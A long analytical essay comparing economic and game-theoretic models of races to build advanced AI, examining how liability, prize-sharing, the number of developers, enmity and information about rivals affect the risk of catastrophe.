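If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence would not work unless the probability of doom was well above 50 percent. In this model, he is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

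The essay treats a ratio of nine as conservative, but a commenter pointed out that the people in charge may disagree. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing may think that building it quickly could let them live more or less forever instead of dying. They would set W much higher, which raises the threshold. A race model can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what leaders value.

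*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

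If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain is greater than c. When the gain is smaller, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and x is 0.1, the threshold for c is 32.

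Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already called the race between states a trust dilemma. They argued that the reasons for the United States to race, namely that winning would bring a decisive military advantage and that its rivals are determined to survive, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

### What one player's restraint changes

The models that find a stag hunt contain the same cancellation as Tan's. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, once one country accelerates, both lose c whether or not the second accelerates too. Staying at the baseline would only make the second country less likely to be first, so it also accelerates, however large c is. In the LessWrong essay, doom is equally likely whether one side builds or both do.

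What separates the two sides is their assumption about the rival. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. With the essay's payoffs, a player that builds instead of holding back changes its own expected payoff by

qW − t(1 − q)D.

The first term is the gain from better odds, which the player gets regardless of what the rival does. The second is the added danger, which counts against building only if the rival would have held back. Tan in effect sets t to zero, so the danger drops out. The essay's 10 percent threshold comes from setting t to one. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player facing a 20 percent risk should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. At a 50 percent risk, 11 percent confidence is enough. Greater danger therefore makes restraint more attractive, unless the player is certain that its rival will build.

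Tan justifies the assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while the suicide region concerns a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. But a rival in a race will not necessarily deploy immediately. In the example where the AI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, but if nobody deploys, neither player loses anything. A player that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too. Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this, because a leader that could verify that its rival was unable to deploy would go back to weighing the danger.

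The fact that companies and countries are racing also doesn't show which game they are in, since mutual racing is an equilibrium of both. Grace (2026) distinguishes between people going fast and incentives that reward going fast in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Grace compares developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

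Restraint can also reduce danger when the rival keeps racing. Suppose that a player that races alone takes 10 points from its rival, while two racers gain nothing from each other. If the first racer creates all the danger, and each player loses 15 points to it, racing alone yields −5. Against a racer, holding back yields −25 and racing yields −15, so the game is a stag hunt. If instead each racer adds its own danger, which takes another 15 points from each player, racing against a racer yields −30. A player then does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. If each racer's danger takes only 6 points from each player, both race and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

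*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause to make their AI safe. A win by racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a win after a pause carries none. A state that pauses may still win, especially if it is ahead. Suppose, with odds invented for illustration, that the rival is racing, the winner takes everything, and the leading state would win 90 percent of the time by racing and 50 percent of the time by pausing. The leader should pause if a catastrophe is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. The paper finds that when a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause whatever the other does. When it would be less bad, the leader may pause while the follower races, or both may pause only if each trusts the other.

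| Model | Danger removed by holding back if the rival holds back | Danger removed by holding back if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Not part of the comparison | None |
| Abraham and colleagues | All the added danger | None |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | All of it | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | All of it | Some, because the paused state may still win |
| Gan | What the developer's own research would add | What the developer's own research would add |

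The most realistic row depends on where the catastrophe would come from. If, as in the essay, the first superintelligent system determines the outcome, a follower's caution makes little difference. If each developer's experiments could go wrong separately, the dangers add up, so each developer's caution helps. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard favours pacing over racing.

### Making developers pay

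Tan proposes two ways to stop the danger from cancelling out. The first is private liability, which makes the leader alone pay an additional penalty if its AI causes a catastrophe. In the example, the value at which a player prefers to lead is 20 without the penalty. A penalty of 100 raises this threshold to 120, which is enough to close the suicide region. Tan recommends a penalty of 2D, or 200, which raises the threshold to 220. Deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together at that value, because together they lose 200 in a catastrophe.

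Even perfect liability would address only one of the forces in Gan's model. If developers had to pay for their rivals' losses, they would consider all the danger their research creates for the industry, as in the third row of Gan's results, and the baseline risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest instead would lower it to 12 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, perfect liability does slightly better than removing the contest, lowering the risk to about 8 percent rather than about 10 percent.

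Real liability is much weaker, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing other people $20 trillion. Under full liability, the shortcut would add $200 billion to what the company expects to pay. But the company can pay at most $1 trillion, so the shortcut adds only $10 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion (a thousandth of the harm in this example), all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover.

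The limit is even more severe in a race model. In Gan's model, a developer that causes a catastrophe already loses its business and any prize, so a court could take nothing more from it. Liability for such a catastrophe would therefore not change the racing hurdle. Liability could change a developer's behaviour only by making it pay for accidents that it would otherwise survive with money left over.

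For accidents of that kind, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends rules like those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, even if it was not at fault, and the law would cap its liability so that insurers could cover it. A company can't pay more than it has even without a cap, so adding one need not make it more careless. If insurers charge careless developers more, developers also have a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

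After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to collect. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. This amounts to a fine for uncertified deployment. Tan's formula, however, multiplies the penalty by the probability of catastrophe, as if the developer paid only when one occurred. If the developer is certain to lose the money, the required sum is 2(1 − q)D, which is 100 in the example instead of 200. That would still be far beyond any company's means if D stands for the ruin of the world. The fine also would not restrain a developer whose certifier had mistakenly approved an unsafe system.

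Tan also argues that penalties for smaller disasters would help prevent extinction, because a developer can't tell in advance how badly an unsafe AI will behave. This is plausible for precautions that make both kinds of disaster less likely. But a precaution that helps only against extinction wouldn't reduce the damages a developer would have to pay, so liability gives the developer no reason to invest in it.

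Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause like the one that Bova and colleagues modelled. The share that delays deployment until it benefits the two players together is

S = (1 − q)D / [I + 2(1 − q)D].

In the example, the follower must receive about 45 percent of the value. If D rises to 1,000, the figure is 49.5 percent, so a severe enough danger requires an almost equal split. This payment is due only if the AI works and people are alive to receive it, unlike damages for an extinction. But Tan also assumes that the winner of the race would gain military, economic and political dominance over the loser. A winner that powerful could refuse to pay, and a rival that expected this would have as much reason to race as before.

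## Do more competitors mean less spending on safety?

Liability and prize-sharing change what rivals stand to gain or lose. Governments can also change the number of rivals, by allowing or blocking mergers or by funding their own developer. In the 2013 model, extra teams usually made the race more dangerous. In most later models, a developer with no rivals takes less risk than two that compete, but the effect of adding a third or fourth developer varies from model to model.

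### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" once AGI arrives but delays the arrival. If more firms share the same industry-wide resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, their expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but they race anyway.

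An invented example shows how these results can arise. Suppose n firms share a pool of resources equally, and spending the whole pool on speed would produce AGI after a year on average. Each firm spends a share v of its budget on speed, and the risk of catastrophe if it wins is also v. A firm that wins without a catastrophe gets 100 and the others get nothing, while every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. Firms discount the future by 2.5 percent a year.

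A firm that finishes first gets 100(1 − v) − 100v, or 100 − 200v, on average. Shifting a little more money to speed makes finishing first more likely, but it also makes any win more dangerous, which costs the firm another 200v for each unit of speed it adds. By finishing, the firm also gives up C, the value to it of letting the race go on. It therefore stops adding speed when

100 − 400v = C.

C is the value to a firm of the race continuing. It equals the average payoff to each firm when somebody finishes, 100(1 − v)/n − 100v, discounted for the wait. The firm spends 25 percent of its budget on speed if C is zero, less if C is positive, and more if C is negative. Adding firms lowers C because each firm is less likely to win but just as exposed to a catastrophe.

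| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Average payoff to each firm when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 11.2 years | 82 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.8 years | 19 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 years | −9 |
| 8 | 30% | 3.3 years | −21 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With four firms, each expects to lose 9 points when AGI arrives, but a firm that stayed out would lose about 27, because it would still be exposed to catastrophes the others caused but couldn't win the prize. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. The suicide region in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the same cause.

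Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the example, larger budgets shorten the wait, which moves C further from zero. If the firms expect to gain from the race, a shorter wait makes it worth more to them, so they are more careful. If they expect to lose from it, a shorter wait brings the loss closer, so each tries harder to at least win the prize. Cutting every budget by 90 percent therefore raises the risk from 21 to 23 percent with two firms, but lowers it from 27 to 26 percent with four.

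These changes are small and concern only the risk once AGI arrives. The same cut would delay AGI by decades, which could lower the risk by far more than two percentage points if people used the time to learn about safety. The result is still a reason for caution about limits on computing power, because a limit that slows a small industry may also leave each firm with less to spend on safety.

### When each lab brings its own computers

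A new developer may instead bring chips and staff that the industry didn't have before. Gan adds labs this way, each with as much computing power as the others. The racing hurdle, the monthly cut in hazard needed to persuade a lab to slow down, rises with each added rival.

| Labs | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
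| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

When the third lab enters, the share of computing power spent on capability research rises from 11 to 50 percent. The takeoff period shortens by only about a third, because an extra percentage point saves little time once a lab is already fast. A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already put as much into capability research as the model allows.

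The figures depend on Gan's assumption that, at any given research share, each of N labs creates one Nth of the industry's hazard. If research shares stay the same, a new lab therefore leaves the total hazard unchanged and makes its rivals' research less dangerous. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, not to estimate how another lab would change physical risk.

In a variant, each lab creates a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the original industry total. The condition for a lab to accept another month of delay becomes

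M ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π,

where M is still the fall in hazard if three labs all arrive a month later, r is the discount rate, κ is the decisiveness of the contest and π is the prize's share of everything the N labs have at stake. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. It falls after three because each lab is less likely to win, so the prize matters less to it compared with the business it keeps even if it loses.

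Each lab may therefore slow down as rivals enter, while the industry becomes more dangerous. Five labs have the same hurdle as two, so they would choose the same research share, but together they would create two and a half times the hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk rises with every entrant, although Gan doesn't prove that it always must. This variant seems closer to reality, since another lab's dangerous experiments don't make the existing labs' experiments safer. On that view, the better argument against many labs is that something can go wrong in more places, rather than that each lab becomes more careless.

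### How much danger a newcomer adds

An earlier paper by Mattias Polborn, who also co-wrote the model with a fixed pool, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds that two competitors are the most dangerous number and that adding more reduces recklessness. In this paper's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes everyone.

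Only the most reckless player affects the danger. A player that is more careful than a rival weakens its own AI without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless. No player goes further, because extra recklessness would strengthen its AI but also increase the danger to itself. With N equal players, a small increase in strength raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The added danger is the same however many players there are, so extra recklessness becomes less attractive as rivals enter.

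But a player with more rivals also has less to lose, because its expected share of the prize is smaller. Polborn's formula combines the two effects. The pressure to loosen restrictions is

α(N − 1)w / [N(N + w)],

where α is decisiveness and w is the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth less than a catastrophe would cost, the pressure is greatest with two players. If it is worth ten times as much, the pressure is greatest with four. The claim that two is the worst number therefore holds only for players that fear catastrophe more than they want to win. And however many players there are, complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, since one careful player can't remove a danger that the others create.

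In Gan's model, too, the chance of winning responds to speed in proportion to (N − 1)/N². But in Gan's baseline, the danger from a lab's own research falls faster, as 1/N, so an extra rival makes racing more attractive. When Gan holds each lab's danger fixed, the pressure to race can fall as more labs enter, as it does in Polborn's model. The remaining difference between the two models is whether the dangers from different labs are added together.

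How much another lab adds to the danger depends on whether labs would fail for the same reasons. Suppose three labs each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent. If all three rely on the same method, and it works for everyone or for no one, the chance is still 10 percent. Polborn's common threshold is the second case, so a lab that copies the leader adds no danger.

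*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes that only the most advanced technology creates danger. If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they push the leading technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They go no further, and the second firm adds no danger, if advancing raises a firm's profits by the same percentage regardless of its rival's progress. They may go further if a rival's progress increases that percentage.

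### Learning from a rival's mistakes

When firms use similar technology, one can also learn from the other's failures. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy an AI product immediately or spend a period testing it first. Testing may miss a fault, but deployment reveals for certain whether a product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

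Suppose that two firms can test their products perfectly and each product has an even chance of being safe. A firm alone in the market earns 100 a period from a safe product and pays 120 in liability for an unsafe one, so deploying without a test loses 10 on average. If both firms are in the market, they split these gains and losses equally, except that a firm that deployed first keeps 80 percent of later sales. Deploying first is worth an extra 30 if both products are safe, but nothing extra if the rival's product fails its test, because the rival never enters the market.

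If the two products are independent, both are safe a quarter of the time, so being first is worth 7.5. Neither firm would accept a loss of 10 for that. If the products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe half the time and being first is worth 15. Each firm then deploys without testing, whatever the other does, although together they would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They show that, with perfect testing, such a race becomes more likely as the products become more alike or the advantage of going first grows.

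Firms may race even when their products are independent. If one firm deploys immediately, the other can do the same and bear only half of the first period's loss. Its half is 5, less than the 7.5 at stake, so it deploys too. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms wait and a bad one where both deploy immediately, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a "fear of missing out".

Competition can also produce too little deployment. If the products are still identical, but tests catch only 70 percent of unsafe products and the liability rises to 180, a firm that deploys alone breaks even, while its rival waits to learn whether the product is safe and earns 10. If both deploy immediately, each earns 5, and if both wait, each earns about 2. Each firm prefers to let the other take the risk, so both wait, even though their combined earnings would be highest if at least one deployed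 immediately.

"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' combined profits. When an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually better off if neither firm deploys before testing. In their model, each firm also survives the other's failures. Waiting to learn from a rival's failure therefore makes sense only for accidents that people can recover from, since no developer could learn from a catastrophe that destroyed them all.

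The similarity of AI systems therefore weakens the case for having fewer developers in one way, because an additional developer adds less danger if its system would fail only where others fail anyway. But similarity also strengthens the case, because rivals' products are more likely to succeed together and compete for the same customers, which increases the reward for deploying first.

### Fewer developers, or a careful new one

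Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. In the fixed-pool example, merging four firms into two lowers the risk from 27 to 21 percent. It also leaves fewer firms than the critical number, so additional resources make them safer.

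Whether a merger slows research depends on what happens to the computing power. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two removes one lab and its chips. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a lab that pooled two labs' chips and still put half of them into capability research would finish in about 14 months instead of 18. The merged lab would be safer only if it used its stronger position to go slower.

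Dziuda acknowledged that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. Gan's model leaves out prices and customers, so it can't show how much the public would lose from having fewer developers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Concentration also carries a safety risk. Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's concern about single points of failure, where a flaw in one dominant model could disrupt banks, hospitals and other services at the same time.

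Even a monopolist might not deploy at the right time. Choi and colleagues show that its incentives match society's only if its liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the harm from an unsafe product and C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit from a safe one. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, it should pay for a third of the harm. Lower liability would make it deploy too readily, and higher liability would make it hold back products worth releasing.

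Labs could also share their research without merging. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would face the full danger that its own research added. But a lab that delayed publishing would regain a head start, labs could keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. Mergers face fewer of these problems because the partners have no reason to hide findings from each other.

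A government can also make the industry safer by adding a developer. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. Suppose such a project joins the four firms in the fixed-pool example. It is as fast as each of them but carries no risk, because the government pays separately for its safety. The overall risk falls from 27 to 21 percent, almost entirely because the public project sometimes wins. The private firms become only slightly more cautious, reducing the share of their budgets spent on speed from 27.0 to 26.5 percent.

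With only two private firms, the overall risk falls from 21 to 15 percent, but the firms become slightly less careful because the public project takes away part of what they expected to gain from the race. With four firms, they expected to lose from the race, so the chance that the public project will end it safely gives them less reason to hurry. In both cases, the public project reduces the risk only if it is fast enough to win some of the time.

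## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a closer race is more dangerous. The runner-up in that model never deploys its technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let a player that is behind deploy anyway and perhaps win. In their model, the danger can fall when the laggard catches up.

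### Deploy now or learn more

The model has two players, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period they see each other's level and choose whether to wait or deploy. A player at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A player at level 1 can build only the weaker version, which is new to it and poorly understood. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. It then wins for certain, unless its rival is also at level 3, in which case each has an even chance of winning. After each period, every player below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up. Players can therefore invest in safety only by waiting or, at level 2, by choosing the weaker version.

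Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The player with the stronger version acts first, or a randomly chosen player if the versions are equally strong. The other player gets a turn only if the first player's attempt fails harmlessly. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, the race continues.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both players −1. These are the 2013 model's payoffs minus 1, so enmity, e, means the same as before. Stafford and colleagues assume e is below 1.

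### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

Suppose a laggard at level 1 is almost sure to lose if it waits. Let p be the chance that an attempt with its technology settles the race, through either victory or disaster, and let d be the chance of disaster alone. If the laggard keeps trying until something happens, the result is a disaster with probability d/p. That is its expected loss from gambling, while losing the race would cost it e. Gambling is therefore worthwhile, roughly, when

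e × p > d.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and d is 11 percent. A laggard whose p is 14 percent has only a 3 percent chance of winning at each attempt, and its gamble ends in disaster 79 percent of the time. It still gambles, because an expected loss of 0.79 is better than the 0.9 it would lose by waiting. If p is 11.5 percent, the gamble ends in disaster 96 percent of the time, so the laggard waits. If enmity were 0.5, it would wait in both cases.

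The laggard's decision strongly affects the overall risk, the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. When p is 14 percent and the other settings are those Stafford and colleagues use to chart this result, the overall risk is 41 percent while one player is behind and 7 percent once the players are level. A laggard that catches up can deploy technology as strong as before with a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 11 percent. When p is 11.5 percent, the overall risk is about 8 percent in both situations because the laggard no longer gambles.

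Level players may take risks too. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each loses half the time, at an average cost of e/2. A player that tries the weaker version instead has a chance p of settling the race, which saves it pe/2 on average, but it adds that version's risk of disaster, w. Deploying is worthwhile when

e × p > 2w.

Stafford and colleagues prove that whether a close race is safer depends on the product of e and p. If the product is at most 2w, everyone waits and there is no risk. Somewhat above 2w, the laggard waits while it is behind but deploys once it is level, so catching up raises the risk. Above a higher threshold, the laggard deploys immediately, so catching up lowers the risk. The laggard therefore deploys only if it is both hostile enough and capable enough. The proof requires w to be low, d to be intermediate, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough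 or quickly enough.

### How a laggard makes the leader reckless

A laggard that deploys can also lead the leader to choose a riskier version. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk for a player at level 2. Suppose deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a 16 percent risk. If the laggard waits, the leader's expected loss is about 0.11 with the weaker version and 0.17 with the strongest, so it chooses the weaker one. If the laggard deploys, the leader's expected loss is about 0.27 with the weaker version and 0.18 with the strongest, so it chooses the strongest.

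The leader switches to the strongest version because the weaker one gives it only an even chance of acting before the laggard. With the strongest version, the leader always acts first, and the laggard gets a turn only 5 percent of the time. The leader accepts more danger from its own technology to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster or win. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the incentive to start a preventive war.

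### When safer technology raises the risk

The same example shows how a safety improvement can backfire. The table shows the safest equilibrium for different levels of d, the risk from deploying at the limit of one's knowledge. The overall risks follow from the paper's settings, in which an attempt with the weaker version settles the race half the time and an attempt with the strongest settles it 95 percent of the time. Each player has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level after each period.

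| Risk at the limit of knowledge (d) | Leader | Laggard | Both, once level | Overall risk with one ahead | Overall risk once level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to about 17% | Strongest version | Deploys | Strongest version | 5% to 18% | 5% to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Strongest version | 9% to 10% | 18% to 21% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version | 4% | 9% |

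Above 17 percent, the laggard finds its only version too dangerous to use. Above about 20 percent, players who are level also avoid the strongest version. The leader then has less to fear from the laggard catching up, so it stops deploying and waits until it has mastered the technology.

Now suppose that researchers make deployment safer, reducing d from 18 to 15 percent. Both players now deploy at full strength, and the overall risk with one player ahead rises from 9 to 16 percent. It would have fallen slightly if their choices had stayed the same. Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called risk compensation. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, since the players have no stronger version to switch to, but d must fall below about 9 percent before the risk is lower than it was at the start. If d started above 20 percent, no improvement in this example is large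 enough to achieve that unless the weaker version becomes safer too.

Hostile players respond differently because they are already taking the risk. With an enmity of 0.6, they deploy at full strength until d reaches about 31 percent, so cutting d from 25 to 19 percent lowers the overall risk from 27 to 20 percent. When enmity is 0.3, the same cut raises the overall risk from 4 to 10 percent. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

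In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of the gain. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. Labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Across the productivity improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Gan's labs can speed up a little at a time, while the players in the other model must jump from one version to another. These jumps make a reversal easier to produce, so the size of the effect in the table is a poor guide to real developers.

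The reversal also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Stafford and colleagues always select the safest one, to study danger in the best case. With an enmity of 0.3 and d at 25 percent, two level players could both use the weaker version, for an overall risk of 9 percent. Both using the strongest version, for a risk of 26 percent, is also an equilibrium, because a player that became cautious alone would mostly just let its rival act first. In that equilibrium, making the strongest version safer reduces the risk, since risk compensation can make things worse only if the players were being careful before the improvement.

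Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they reduce the danger substantially, or work on the less powerful version instead. The second suggestion seems safer. Withholding results requires knowing that rivals are holding back, and if they aren't, the delay leaves everyone exposed to a danger the research could have reduced.

### Why lower enmity helps

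A safer technology makes each attempt less dangerous but encourages more attempts. Catching up gives a laggard safer options but can also tempt it to use them. Higher enmity, by contrast, makes losing worse without changing how dangerous any version is, so it only gives players more reason to deploy early or at full strength. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that higher enmity can raise the overall risk but never lowers it. In the example with one player ahead, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the highest overall risk from about 18 to 33 percent.

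Rivalry can have the opposite effect in other dynamic models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh find that level firms can sustain pacing when the hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed. A higher β means that rivals do each other more harm, but it lowers this threshold, because the firms gain less from advancing together. β measures profits lost during the race and e measures the loss from a rival's final victory, so the results don't contradict each other. They do mean that making firms less competitive in general is not the same as making defeat less painful.

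Sharing the winner's gains acts directly on the pain of defeat. In the donation pledge that Bova and colleagues model, let t be the share of its profits that the winner gives away, and let z be how bad the firms think these donations are compared with a disaster. The pledge changes enmity to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − tz).

If firms pledge half their winnings and z is 0.4, an enmity of 0.6 falls to 0.375. The two models measure payoffs on the same scale, so this reduction applies in both. When one player is ahead, with d at 25 percent and the table's other settings, the reduction lowers the overall risk from 27 to 8 percent. The pledge does nothing if z is 1, because the losers don't benefit from the donations. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw from a pledge after learning who is ahead, which matters in a race where the gap is visible. Shared ownership, which Bostrom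 suggested, doesn't depend on the choice of good causes.

Similar aims could also lower enmity, but they are hard to verify. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. This reveals little about their enmity. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, even two bitter enemies who are level always do better if both wait, since each still wins half the time and nobody causes a disaster. A better test would be how much risk of catastrophe each would accept to stop the other from winning.

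### From states to firms

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is about states and weapons, although a footnote mentions similar dynamics between technology companies. It is still a working paper marked preliminary, and Fudenberg and Koh cited the November 2022 version in September 2026. Several extensions make it more relevant to firms. The main results hold if a disaster harms only the player that causes it, although the leader then has no reason to act early to prevent a rival's disaster. They also largely hold if level 3 is no safer than the lower levels. This second extension matters for AI because developers can't be sure they will ever completely master the technology.

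With three players, a single leader with two laggards is safest when either enmity or the laggards' capability is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. The gap between the top two firms is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous a race with several firms is, because a third firm may be the one with a reason to take risks.

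Enmity probably varies more among firms than a model with one value of e allows. A large company with other profitable businesses can survive losing the AI race, but one that has borrowed heavily to compete might go bankrupt. If its managers care only about the company's survival, defeat is almost as bad for them as a disaster, which puts e close to 1. By this reasoning, the most dangerous laggard would be a firm with strong technology that wouldn't survive losing. It would be less dangerous if it could sell itself to a rival, but states have no equivalent option. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which is some evidence that being behind affects behaviour directly.

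In this model, neither helping laggards nor holding them back reduces the danger in every case. The danger can fall if help brings a capable, hostile laggard level with the leader, or if the lead is so large that the laggard gives up. Help that stops partway can be the worst of the three, because it may turn a hopeless laggard into one willing to gamble. Leaked or stolen research could have this effect without anyone intending it. Stafford and colleagues warn against making the gap the main target of policy and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

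*The IAEA Solution*, a companion paper, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for leading are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two developers.

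## Does knowing how far rivals have got make developers more careful?

A pact between a leader and a laggard requires each to know roughly where the other stands. Yet in the 2013 model, letting developers see each other's capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues revisited that result with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Their model keeps the 2013 payoffs, capabilities and safety levels, but the winner depends partly on luck. They concluded that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

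### A contest that luck can decide

A competitor's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now only improves the odds. If A's score is ahead of B's by L, the odds of A winning are

exp(m × L) to 1

where exp(z) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power z, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 57 percent chance of winning if m is 3, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes the one from 2013, under which the higher score always wins.

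*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, discussed what would make an AI race decisive. If progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known algorithms, the developer with the most resources will usually win. If researchers are still searching among many possible algorithms, a weaker developer may win by luck.

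Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the country then spent far more on speed relative to safety.

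### Far apart or level

Suppose that two developers know each other's capabilities and are equally capable. If one trims its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. As in the 2013 model, winning instead of losing is worth e × s, where e is enmity, and the cut costs ε/2. Setting the expected gain, mesε/4, equal to that cost gives

s = 2 / (em)

or total safety if em is 2 or less. When capabilities differ, the same reasoning gives one equation for each developer. Solving the two together produces these risks of catastrophe for an enmity of 0.9:

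| Capability gap | m = 3 | m = 6 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

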